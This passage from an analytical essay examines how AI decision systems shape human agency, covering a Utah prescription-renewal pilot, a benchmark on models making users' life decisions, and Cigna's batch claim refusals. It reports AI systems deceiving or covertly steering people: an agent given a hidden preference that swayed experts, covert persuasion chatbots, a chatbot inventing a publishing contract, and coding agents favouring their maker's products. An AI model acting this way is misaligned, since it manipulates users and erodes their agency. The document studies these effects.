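Utah's agreement with Doctronic delegates a much narrower decision than the one on the ward. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* limits the system to 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of medicines that a licensed professional has already prescribed. The system cannot start or change a treatment, or renew controlled substances. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, it can renew 191 drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control, and the company excluded all injectable drugs.

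Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes the procedure, for which patients pay $4. The system checks who the patient is and whether they are in Utah, then asks about symptoms, side effects, other medicines and whether they have been taking the drug. It looks for drug interactions and other warning signs. If it finds none, it is meant to send the renewal to a pharmacy. Otherwise, it refers the patient to a clinician.

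This would let the system approve a request on its own but not permanently deny one. The limit protects patients from losing a medicine because of the system's mistake. However, once physicians stop reviewing every case, the mistakes they are least likely to see are wrongly approved renewals.

Results from the first five months give some idea of how common these might be. Fierce Healthcare reported that the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases. The first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91 per cent of them and wanted more information about the other 9 per cent, which a fully automated system would have sent to the pharmacy. A second physician usually thought the extra information unnecessary. The 97 per cent figure in these results counts every case in which either physician approved, which is a weaker standard than agreement with a given doctor. The physicians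 worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review.

The system referred the other 28 per cent of cases to physicians, who thought it had been too cautious in 31 per cent of those. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more, which would give it a larger role in every later renewal.

Seven months into the pilot, Doctronic was still in the first phase, and a physician had to authorise every renewal. Utah had agreed to hand over the decision but had not yet done so. The system was at level 5 on the 1978 scale, and it will move to level 7 or above when renewals go out without review. Fierce Healthcare reported that physicians would then check 10 per cent of cases and later a random sample, which differs from the plan to review the next 1,000 requests in each group afterwards.

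The state can still change the terms. In *Healthcare AI*, an undated presentation to the medical board, it reported that it had removed one drug from the list, tightened the requirements on health records and received about 40 proposals for new pilots. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists Legion, Nolla and August AI as three more companies with pilots as of October 2026.

Legion's terms link authority to measured ability more closely. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation*, physicians review the first 250 requests before any prescription goes out, and their agreement with Legion's system must exceed 98 per cent. They review the next 1,000 afterwards, and agreement must exceed 99 per cent. The company moves to monthly random checks only after meeting both standards. Neither the 91 nor the 97 per cent reported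 for Doctronic would meet the first standard, although the two pilots may count agreement differently. Legion's patients can also get a human review by asking for one, which gives them some control over how much of the decision the system makes.

### When users ask a chatbot to decide

People can ask a chatbot whether to leave a job or a marriage without a regulator first having to waive a law. The person asking grants the authority and is usually the one most affected. Suppose the patient from the ward is now at home and frightened of bleeding. He asks a chatbot whether to stop taking the anticoagulant, and says he is too tired to think about it and will do whatever it tells him.

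Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) built *HumanAgencyBench* to test AI models on six behaviours that the researchers think support human agency, such as asking clarifying questions and correcting misinformation. In the "Defer Important Decisions" test, a simulated user asks the model to make an important life decision and says they will act on the answer. In early trials the models consistently handed such decisions back to the user, so the researchers made the test harder by having the user argue that the model should decide, for example because the user is stressed.

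A language model, GPT-4.1, wrote 3,000 candidate requests for each behaviour and rated their quality. The researchers kept the best 2,000, sorted them into 500 clusters by similarity and took one from each cluster. Another model, o3, then marked the replies. Each reply started with ten points and lost points for each fault on a list. The researchers averaged the marks and converted them to percentages.

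The 25 models scored 39.2 per cent on average for handing decisions back. Results varied widely by developer:

| Developer | Average score for handing important decisions back |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 59.5% |
| Google | 42.5% |
| Meta | 30.3% |
| OpenAI | 26.1% |
| xAI | 17.8% |

OpenAI's models ranged from 48.8 per cent for o3 to 2.1 per cent for GPT-4.1-Mini. The typical reply expressed hesitation about making the decision but then recommended a course of action anyway.

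The rankings hardly changed when the researchers had three other models mark 20 of the 25 models, so o3 probably didn't get the highest score of any OpenAI model just because o3 was also the judge. The marks from o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also agreed more closely for this behaviour than for any other. A more serious limitation is that each test was a single request written by a machine, with one reply, so the scores don't show what an assistant would do if a real user kept insisting. The results describe the assistants of 2025, as the newest models tested included GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude 4.1 Opus, which their developers have since replaced.

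On the 1978 scale, a chatbot's recommendation to "keep taking it" is at level 4, the same as the conventional program on the ward, which leaves the decision with the user. But the patient has said in advance that he will do whatever the chatbot recommends. If he keeps his word, the recommendation determines what happens, so the CJEU's reasoning about lenders fits his situation, even though he is not a lender and Article 22 was not written for cases like his.

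Sturgeon and colleagues assume that people should not rely on a brief exchange with a current model for consequential decisions. They argue that such reliance makes people less the source of their own actions. Choosing to delegate can also be an exercise of agency, as when a patient asks a trusted physician to decide for him. But the physician can examine him and ask what he is afraid of, while a chatbot that answers at once has only what he typed to go on. A chatbot that merely told him the choice was his would leave him as frightened and uninformed as before. A better reply would warn him that stopping his medication suddenly could cause a clot, ask whether he has had any bleeding, and urge him to call his physician before the next dose is due.

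## How a recommendation changes what people decide

Suppose the physician on the ward starts the anticoagulant after the system recommends it. She might have started it anyway, so her agreement alone doesn't show that the recommendation influenced her. Influence is the difference between what she decides with the system's output and what she would have decided with no recommendation or with a different one. These two comparisons can give different answers.

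She might have started the drug without any advice but withheld it if the system had recommended withholding it. Her decision would then depend on the system's recommendation, even though this patient received the same treatment as they would have without the system. Alternatively, seeing any recommendation might prompt her to recheck the chart and find that the patient has had a clot before. She would then start the drug whatever the system recommended, but would have withheld it without the system.

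Because researchers cannot watch the same physician make the same decision afresh under both conditions, they record people's opinions before and after showing them advice, or randomly assign different advice to many people and compare the averages. The faulty program that showed physicians a random number would be an accidental experiment of the second kind. If patients with high numbers received the drug more often than patients with low ones, the number influenced the physicians.

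### Weight of advice

For numerical estimates, psychologists often use the weight of advice. It is the distance someone moves towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the advice and their first estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose the physician estimates a frail patient's risk of a serious bleed at 20 per cent, the system estimates it at 60 per cent, and she then revises her estimate to 50 per cent. She has moved 30 of the 40 percentage points between the two original estimates, so the weight of advice is 0.75. It would have been 0 if she had ignored the system and 1 if she had adopted its estimate.

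A large weight doesn't always change the treatment. If she withholds the drug from anyone whose risk of a bleed is above 10 per cent, she would withhold it at either 20 or 50 per cent. With another patient, she might start at 9 per cent, see an estimate of 29 and settle on 11. The weight is only 0.1, but her estimate is now above her threshold, so she withholds the drug.

The weight also doesn't show whether she was right to change her estimate. If the frail patient's true risk was 60 per cent, she reduced her error from 40 points to 10. If it was 10 per cent, she increased her error from 10 points to 40.

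The formula also gives erratic results when the advice is close to the first estimate, and no result when they are equal, so it can't capture any confidence a physician may gain from advice that agrees with her. Studies that use it have to ask people for an estimate before showing them the advice, but on a real ward, the physician may see the recommendation before she has formed an estimate of her own.

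### How much the person contributes

Douer and Meyer (2018) measured the person's share in the result in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. They call this share responsibility, in the causal sense, which is separate from whether anyone deserves blame. Their measure uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. If a variable can take several values with probabilities *p*, its entropy *H* is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over those values. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that is certain has an entropy of 0.

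In the general formula, the numerator is the uncertainty that remains about the system's final action once we know everything the machine measured, calculated and selected. The denominator is the total uncertainty about that action. When the machine gives a recommendation, *Y*, and a person makes the final choice, *X*, the formula reduces to:

responsibility = *H*(*X* | *Y*) ÷ *H*(*X*)

Suppose the ward system recommends "start" for half of the patients, and the physician follows each recommendation 85 per cent of the time. Before we know the recommendation, her choice is as uncertain as a coin toss, so the denominator is 1 bit. Once we know it, the remaining uncertainty is −(0.85 log₂ 0.85 + 0.15 log₂ 0.15), or about 0.61 bits, so her score is about 0.61. If she follows the system 99 per cent of the time, her score falls to about 0.08.

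Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a simplified autonomous weapon that classifies each object it detects as a target or not. An operator decides whether to fire, using the classification and her own information. If the machine is reliable, a rational operator will fire more readily when it classifies an object as a target and less readily when it does not. This reliance is sensible, but it reduces her share in the outcome. Douer and Meyer found that this share is often low even when people perform major functions, and concluded that policies of keeping humans "in the loop" are misleading.

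In their model, it also makes no difference whether the weapon needs the operator's approval to fire or fires unless she stops it, because they assume she always makes a choice. That assumption may not hold for a physician who is busy elsewhere.

A more serious flaw is that the measure attributes everything the machine's output leaves unexplained to the person, because Douer and Meyer assume that there is no noise inside the combined system. A physician who wants to follow every recommendation but clicks the wrong box at random for 15 patients in every 100 would score 0.61, the same as a colleague who overrides the system for 15 patients in every 100 after examining them. A physician who ignored the system and tossed a coin would get the maximum score of 1.

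The opposite mistake is also possible. If the two kinds of recommendation are equally common, a physician who agrees with each kind 95 per cent of the time scores about 0.29, whether she copies the recommendations or judges independently. The measure shows how well the machine's output predicts her choice, not how much the output influenced it.

A hospital could test whether physicians work independently or copy the system by giving them simulated cases with randomly assigned recommendations. A physician would agree with the system less often than usual if she worked independently, but not if she copied it. To tell careful overrides from mistakes, the hospital would also have to check whether her departures from the advice correspond to relevant facts about the patients.

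### Good advice and bad advice

Automation bias, a readiness to follow a machine's recommendation, harms patients when the recommendation is wrong but may help them when it is right. A trial that measures both effects needs to give some people correct advice, some incorrect advice and some no advice.

Suppose such a trial found that physicians made the right decision for 70 per cent of patients without advice, 90 per cent with correct advice and 50 per cent with incorrect advice. If the system's advice is correct for 80 per cent of patients, physicians who use it will make the right decision for 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82 per cent. The system is therefore worth having even though it misleads physicians about some patients. With these figures, it improves their decisions overall whenever its advice is correct for more than half of patients.

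A hospital that looks only at the overall improvement can miss a group of patients the system harms. If the system is right about only 30 per cent of patients with failing kidneys, the physicians' success rate for that group drops to 62 per cent, which is lower than their rate unaided.

An average can also hide differences between the people who use a system. The Transmitter describes an older study in which 50 professional mammography readers examined cases with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The 6 most skilled readers became significantly worse at finding difficult cancers when they used the software. It was weaker than they were at the hardest cases, so they had the most to lose by relying on it.

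Experts can also be less willing to admit that they were influenced. In another experiment from the same source, researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with manipulated prices. The listed price influenced the agents, who had seven to nine years of experience on average, as strongly as it influenced the students. Most of the students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it and said they relied on the property's features and their professional judgement.

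### An agent with a hidden preference

In a trial mentioned in Pistillo and colleagues' report on AI companies, people chose the option their AI agent covertly favoured 86 per cent of the time. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin describe the trial in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, which the AI company Anthropic published in October 2026. The 50 participants were professionals in causal inference, the use of statistics to estimate what difference something made. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand tasks in this work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

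Each participant evaluated an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommended whether to expand or discontinue it. To reach a recommendation, they had to make four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026) lists some of these decisions in *AI advice and expert judgment*. One was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. Another was whether to adjust for differences in the level of output or compare how output changed over time in farms that did and didn't join.

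For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the participant's agent would favour. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, explains that hidden instructions gave the agent this preference. They also told it to argue honestly, leave the data unchanged and switch if the data clearly favoured the other option. Participants knew they were working with an AI agent, but not that anyone had assigned it a preference.

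Because the agent's preference was random, the trial measures influence in the second sense, the difference the opposite recommendation would have made. Participants were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. The 86 per cent figure is higher because it includes choices that matched the agent's preference by chance. Assuming nobody chose an option because the agent opposed it, about 72 choices in 100 would have changed if the agent had favoured the other option. Half of the remaining 28 would have matched its preference by chance, and adding those 14 to the 72 gives 86.

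Even participants who had already taken a side were 53 points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese report on the trial, neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence.

The agent's preference for a final recommendation raised the chance that participants would choose it by 17 percentage points, but this estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. In an exploratory analysis, however, the agent's preferences on the four earlier decisions were enough to predict 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one. An agent may therefore be able to influence a conclusion through the choice of measure and method, even if the expert gives little weight to its opinion on the conclusion.

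The participants left most of this out of their own accounts. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77 per cent repeated its arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned it. Like the estate agents, they gave professional reasons for choices that something else had strongly affected.

Both options were defensible, so analysts who followed the agent were not making a mistake. The agents also seem to have helped. 凤凰网 reports that 6 per cent of the analyses done with AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55 per cent of those done without it. The median analysis took 65 minutes with AI and 90 without. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result, because the coin flips determined which option the agent favoured, not which analysts had an agent.

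The trial has other limits. Fifty people is a small sample, and the company that makes the agent ran the study. KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. These limits are unlikely to explain away an effect of 72 points, but the smaller effects should be tested in a larger trial.

The trial also does not show how often experts would accept a plainly wrong proposal. Pistillo and colleagues suggest measuring this by mixing deliberately flawed proposals with real ones and counting how many of the flawed ones human reviewers override. US airports test their staff similarly, by adding fake images of weapons to live X-ray feeds. A hospital could use simulated patients so that nobody received the wrong drug, but physicians who suspected a test would probably be more alert than usual.

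### Why eight weeks of covert argument did little

A larger experiment on covert influence had almost the opposite result. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

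Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Open persuasion by AI is powerful in other experiments too. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers and champion debaters, among others, across 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, mainly because they could supply more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

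The AI had a hidden aim in both the analysts' trial and the political experiment, so secrecy alone can't explain why one effect was so much larger. The two settings differ in several other ways:

| | Herdağdelen and colleagues | Velez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What people had to do | Choose an option in order to finish the work | Nothing in particular |
| When the AI argued | At each decision | Only when the subject came up |
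| The view it argued for | One of two options, picked at random | The opposite of the person's existing view |
| What the researchers measured | Choices within a single task | Attitudes after eight weeks |
| Difference it made | 72 points | 1 point |

The most important difference is probably that the analysts had to settle the question while the agent was arguing about it. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes and occasionally hears a remark about economic policy has no reason to reconsider the policy. The open conversation supports this explanation, because people's views shifted much more when the policy was the subject. Political views may also be harder to change than a preference for one statistical method, but the experiments don't separate the two explanations.

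Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because users can avoid openly persuasive conversations with chatbots. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise argues that the persuasive power found in studies has not carried over to the real world. That conclusion is reasonable for politics, where people can ignore the argument, but a physician whose hospital shows her a recommendation for every patient can't avoid the subject and has to decide something. In these respects, her situation is much closer to the analysts' trial.

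People may also resist a machine less than they would a colleague. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it.

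When two colleagues argue, they often bring out a fact that one of them has overlooked. A physician who just accepts or rejects a system's recommendation, without arguing with it, has to look for such facts alone and may miss the chance to find out what is wrong with the advice.

Some covert influence still works through reasons. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The analysts' agent falls somewhere in between. Its arguments were honest and open to inspection, but it hid that a coin flip had decided which side it took. It would have argued for the other option just as readily, so its preference was no evidence that either option was better. An analyst who weighed only the arguments was less at risk of being misled than one who also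 trusted the agent's judgement.

### Influence before the choice

A system can also influence a decision by determining which options people consider. The system on the ward compares "start" with "withhold". A physician without it might also think of giving a lower dose, using compression devices on the patient's legs or waiting for another kidney test. If the screen shows only those two options, she may never think of the others, even though nobody has ruled them out.

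Experiments that vary the recommendation can miss this kind of influence. Suppose physicians without the system use compression devices for 30 patients in every 100, and physicians with it use them for 5. A trial that randomly recommends "start" or "withhold" will measure how many physicians follow each recommendation, but it will miss the drop in device use because both groups see the same two options. A physician could score highly on Douer and Meyer's measure by often overriding the system, while still choosing only between the options it gave her. To detect the influence, the hospital would need to compare her with physicians who had no system or had a system that listed more options.

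The options a system offers depend on earlier decisions about what to measure. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that institutions exercise authority over people before any final choice, when they let a system represent need as a predicted cost or merit as a score. The same happens on the ward if the developer measures success only by clots and bleeds. The system then ignores whether an option would leave the patient steadier on his feet or less anxious, so it may omit options that have only those advantages.

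Ji is most concerned with decisions that change the course of a life. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit used "opting" for knowingly taking on such a change and "drifting" for entering it through inertia or circumstance. Ji argues that AI can make drifting look like opting. For example, someone may choose freely from a ranked list of careers without asking who ranked them or what the list left out.

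Ji describes a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poetry and spent months talking to a chatbot that praised his work. The chatbot eventually promised him a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan and told him where to meet an agent. No agent came, because the chatbot had invented the arrangement. The case shows that a system can add a false option as well as hide a real one. But because it involves deception, it gives little support to Ji's broader claim that accurate rankings and predictions also weaken people's ability to choose. Testing that claim would require comparing the futures people consider with and without such rankings and predictions.

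Programming provides better evidence of quiet influence on options. When a developer asks an AI agent to build an application without specifying which company's AI model the application should use, the agent has to pick one. *The Quiet Bundling* reports an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude used Anthropic's software kit more than 80 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's Codex used OpenAI's kit almost every time. When the researchers told the agents that the other company's product was better, Codex mostly switched, but Claude did not. A user who only checks that the application works may end up with an AI supplier without having chosen one.

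*Agency in the Age of AI* (Swarup, 2025) offers a way to classify these effects by asking how an adversary could reduce someone's agency. The adversary could block the person's actions, steer their goals, persuade them that their goals are out of reach or leave them with only bad options. Swarup points out that all of this can also happen without an adversary. On the ward, a program that never shows a lower dose could convince a patient who fears bleeding that he has to choose between a treatment that frightens him and no treatment.

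The analysts' trial gives little reason to expect that people will feel less in control when a recommendation has changed their decision. Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, argues that psychologists have mostly studied whether people feel in control of their movements and the effects of those movements, and much less whether people feel that a decision originated with them. Kong proposes measuring this feeling separately, since generative AI can affect a decision while someone is still forming it. Such measurements would help researchers study people's experience, but they could not replace a comparison with what people would have decided without the recommendation.

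## What happens to agency when decisions speed up

Hospitals usually buy a decision support system to get decisions sooner, or to get more of them from the same staff, as well as to change what physicians decide. Braun and colleagues ask how the machine "affects and accelerates" decisions, but a system can do either without the other. The random number on the physician's screen changed some of her decisions without saving her any time. A program that fetched test results in a second instead of ten minutes would save her time, but it might not change anything she decides.

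Speed matters to agency because deliberation takes time. Suppose the hospital's rules let the physician overrule the system at any time. If she has 20 minutes for each patient, she can read the chart, ask about earlier bleeds and weigh the two risks. If she has 20 seconds, she has the same authority but little chance to use it. The 1978 scale of automation would put the system at level 4 in both cases.

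### Three kinds of acceleration

When a system answers faster in a single case, the person deciding can have more time to deliberate. Suppose a physician used to spend a quarter of an hour working out both risks, and the system now estimates them as soon as the blood results arrive. If the patient doesn't need the drug until the evening, the physician can spend that quarter of an hour talking to him.

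The hospital may prefer to use the saved time to give her more cases, with three wards instead of one. Each patient then gets less of her attention, even if none of the decisions is urgent.

A system can also act before anyone can step in. Suppose the drug starts unless the physician objects within ten minutes, and nine recommendations arrive together after the morning blood tests. If she needs four minutes to check each one, she can finish only two in time. The other seven patients receive the drug without a review, although the rules gave her a veto for every one of them. With a limit of ten seconds, she could not use her veto properly for even one patient.

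### What a reviewer can check in 96 seconds

A physician who has to review 300 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each (28,800 seconds ÷ 300), if she never takes a break or waits for a record to load.

In 96 seconds she could probably read the recommendation, check the date of the kidney test and look through the patient's other medicines. She would not have time to also read the surgeon's notes and talk to the patient, so she would not hear about the tooth he had out abroad. A short review mostly covers data the system has already used, so it may catch a mistake in how the system handled them but is unlikely to turn up a fact missing from them.

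If a proper review takes five minutes, she can do 96 in a day. If she instead spends 20 seconds on most cases and five minutes on the difficult ones, she can review 81 cases properly and glance at the other 219. This makes sense if she can tell from a glance which patients are difficult. If the system sorts them for her, the hospital is also letting it choose which recommendations get a proper check.

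Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) warn in *The social consequences of AI delegation* that supervision of a system can become a rubber stamp when the volume of cases is high. They ask whether the person supervising has the time, information, incentives and mental engagement to contest the output. Only the time can be checked with arithmetic. Enough time is necessary for a careful review but does not guarantee one.

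### Stroke: less waiting around the decision

In some strokes, a clot blocks one of the large arteries that supply the brain. Specialists can often remove it through a tube inserted at the groin, a procedure called thrombectomy, but the benefit shrinks with every delay. In *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested software that looks for such clots on scans. The software took less than five minutes on average to process a scan and alert the stroke team on their phones. Team members could then check the images and message each other in the same app.

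Four hospitals in the Houston area switched on the alerts one after another, in a mostly random order, which helped the researchers separate the software's effect from other improvements. Among 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, the median time from arrival to the start of the procedure fell from 100 minutes to 88. After adjustment for age, sex and stroke severity, the reduction was 11.2 minutes.

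The software brought specialists to the scan sooner, but they still had to judge what it showed. The trial included only patients who went on to have the procedure, so it cannot show how well the teams dealt with false alarms. It is also unclear how much the saved minutes helped patients. The review *A Decade of Artificial Intelligence in Stroke Care (2015–2025)* reports that the trial found no statistically significant improvement in patients' ability to live independently after 90 days. The odds ratio was 1.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.42 to 4.0, which is compatible with considerable harm or a large benefit. Deaths fell from 31 to 13 per cent, but that comparison did not adjust for differences between the patients, and saving 11 minutes seems too little to explain so large a drop.

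*CATalyze-AI* (Olive-Gadea, Rizzo and colleagues, 2026) followed patients at two hospitals in Catalonia that have to send people elsewhere for a thrombectomy. Neurologists at a larger centre decided remotely whom to transfer, both before and after the hospitals introduced AI software. The median time from arrival to the transfer request was 59 minutes for the 129 patients before the change and 61 minutes for the 136 patients after it. There was no clear effect after adjusting for differences between the groups.

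The time from arrival at the first hospital to thrombectomy nevertheless fell by about 31 minutes. The researchers link this to fewer repeated scans. After the change, the first hospitals scanned the arteries of 81 per cent of patients, up from 28 per cent, and the share who needed another scan at the larger centre fell from 79 to 42 per cent. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. But if the researchers are right, most of the gain came from less waiting after the decision, and the neurologists did not have to decide faster.

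### Cigna: 1.2 seconds per claim

The US health insurer Cigna used software to speed up decisions about whether to pay for tests and treatments that patients had already received. ProPublica described the system, called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), in March 2023. Cigna kept a list of the procedures it accepted for particular illnesses. The software picked out claims that did not match the list, and physicians employed by Cigna as medical directors signed the refusals in batches.

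Regulators told ProPublica that they expect medical directors to examine patient records, review the coverage policy and apply their expertise. Former Cigna employees said that the directors saw no patient records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time", one former Cigna doctor said. Internal documents showed more than 300,000 refusals in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each.

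The number of refusals supports this account even without the 1.2-second figure. One director refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Even if she had spent 40 eight-hour days on nothing else, she would have had less than ten seconds for each. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, but it did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. Cigna (2025) has also denied in court that PxDx is an "algorithm". Whether or not it is one, matching claims against a list is much simpler than what the recommender on the ward does, yet it can still leave a physician with nothing to do but sign.

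People at Cigna did deliberate, but about types of claim rather than individual patients. In 2014 they considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. A company presentation estimated that this would lead Cigna to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save about $2.4 million. Cigna added the test, which effectively decided most of the affected patients' claims before a director had seen any of their names.

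Speed also changed which claims Cigna refused. Former executives said that an ordinary refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so paying small bills was cheaper than reviewing them. Once a refusal took about a second, Cigna could save money by refusing small bills too.

Patients could get a slower decision by appealing. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was meant to detect a deficiency. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of people to appeal against a PxDx refusal. According to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023), around 80 per cent of the refusals that Cigna's customers appealed were overturned. If both figures held for PxDx, appeals would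 overturn 4 in every 100 refusals. We can't infer from the 80 per cent how many of the other refusals were wrong, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal.

### What courts and legislatures have done

Several policyholders sued Cigna in California in 2023. Their insurance plans said that a medical director would determine whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its directors did so. Judge Dale Drozd rejected this argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). He held that the plans' wording did not mean an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that, on the plaintiffs' account, physicians spent 1.2 seconds on a request and so could not even oversee the algorithm.

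As in the Workday case, the judge had to assume that most of the allegations were true. He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified the terms that entitled them to payment. He also found no evidence that PxDx had handled the claims of three of the six plaintiffs. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides had exchanged most of their documents by August 2026, and the trial is set for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

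Legislatures have mostly responded to insurers' use of AI by requiring a human decision. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from using AI as the sole means of refusing, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026) describes laws that four more states passed in 2025. The Texas law is the strictest of these because it prohibits insurers from using AI to make such refusals at all. Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists seven more laws.

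Requiring a physician to make the decision does not by itself solve the problem in the Cigna case. California already reserved these refusals for physicians and other qualified professionals, and a physician had signed each of Cigna's. The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in force since mid-2026, goes further. It requires the medical director to review each refusal individually, exercise "independent medical judgment" and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. An insurer could hardly claim that a 1.2-second review meets these requirements, but the law sets no minimum time. Time limits in this field usually protect patients from long waits. The California Legislature's *California SB 1120* (2024), for example, gives insurers at most 72 hours for urgent decisions. Regulators could check for rubber-stamping by requiring insurers to report how many refusals each reviewer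 signs and the hours spent on them.

Most of these laws restrict fast refusals but not fast approvals. This is reasonable for insurance, where a hasty approval costs the insurer money but a hasty refusal may deny a patient treatment. A hospital cannot apply the same rule to the anticoagulant, because starting the drug risks a bleed and withholding it risks a clot.

### Advice under time pressure

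In 2024 Emely Rosbach and colleagues tested how time pressure affects people who can see the evidence, which the Cigna case doesn't show. They asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. The AI's advice improved the experts' performance overall, but in 7 per cent of cases wrong advice led them to abandon a correct assessment.

Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, though with so few participants the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It seemed to make them worse, because the experts relied more heavily on the wrong advice and their performance fell further. The participants also formed their own view before they saw the advice, so the results may understate the danger for a physician who sees the recommendation first and has no earlier assessment to rely on.

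### Whether a snap decision can be one's own

The directors' refusals suggest a general argument about decisions made too fast for deliberation:

1. A decision is a person's own only if it rests on her own assessment of the reasons in the case.
2. She can assess those reasons only by deliberating.
3. Deliberation takes some minimum amount of time.
4. So if she has less time than that, the decision is not her own.

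But the argument also applies to experts at their best. An emergency physician who sees a patient turn grey and gasp for air acts at once, and we still consider the decision hers. The psychologist Gary Klein found in the 1980s that experienced fire commanders seldom compared options. They recognised the kind of fire and took the first action that seemed workable. If the argument were sound, fewer of people's decisions would be their own as they became more skilled.

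A defender of the argument can give up the second premise and keep the first. The emergency physician reacts quickly because she has treated many such patients, thought about what she did and found out how they fared. Her own practice formed the habit, so her quick reaction draws on earlier deliberation. In 2009 Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who had been much more sceptical of intuition, agreed that it should be trusted only when the situation contains regular patterns and the person has had a good opportunity to learn them.

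This is why Cigna's directors differ from the emergency physician. The directors may have been excellent doctors, but if the former employees are right, they had no patient records to judge from and would have signed the same refusal whether or not the patient's bones hurt. The emergency physician would have acted differently if her patient had been sitting up and chatting. She could also have slowed down if something had looked odd, which a reviewer with 300 cases to finish rarely has time to do. The time a decision takes therefore matters less than whether the person's answer would have changed with the facts.

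People can also deliberate once and then apply the result quickly. Suppose the physician studies the system's record on her ward and concludes that she can accept its advice for patients with a very low risk of bleeding. She may then take only two seconds to accept each recommendation, but she is applying a policy that she has thought about and can revise. The directors also applied a policy, but nothing suggests that each director had examined the list and endorsed it.

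A physician who has worked with the system since her first day is harder to classify. She may glance at a patient and feel sure that he needs the drug, just as an expert would. But if she formed that habit largely by agreeing with recommendations, it reflects the developer's judgement of how bad a bleed is compared with a clot. The habit is her own only if practice also taught her when the system was wrong. To learn this, she would have to judge some patients before seeing the recommendation and find out later what happened to them.

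## What users need to know, and when they may be presumed to know it

Practice can teach a physician when a system is likely to be wrong, but her early mistakes can harm patients, so she needs some information before she first uses it. Braun and colleagues' third demand is to reconsider how informed we can presume people to be. To do that, we have to ask what there is to know about a system and whom we may presume to know it.

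### Five things to know about a system

A physician can know that an AI system contributed to a result without knowing what its developer built it for. She can know both and still have no idea how reliable it is for cases like the one in front of her. How the system works in general is a further matter, and so is why it gave this particular output. The physician, the patient and the hospital need different parts of this knowledge:

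| What there is to know | Physician | Patient | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| That an AI system is involved | Yes, to judge where a result in the record came from | Yes, so that he can ask about it or object | Yes, for every ward that uses one |
| What the developer built it for | Yes, to notice a patient it doesn't suit | In outline | Yes, before buying it |
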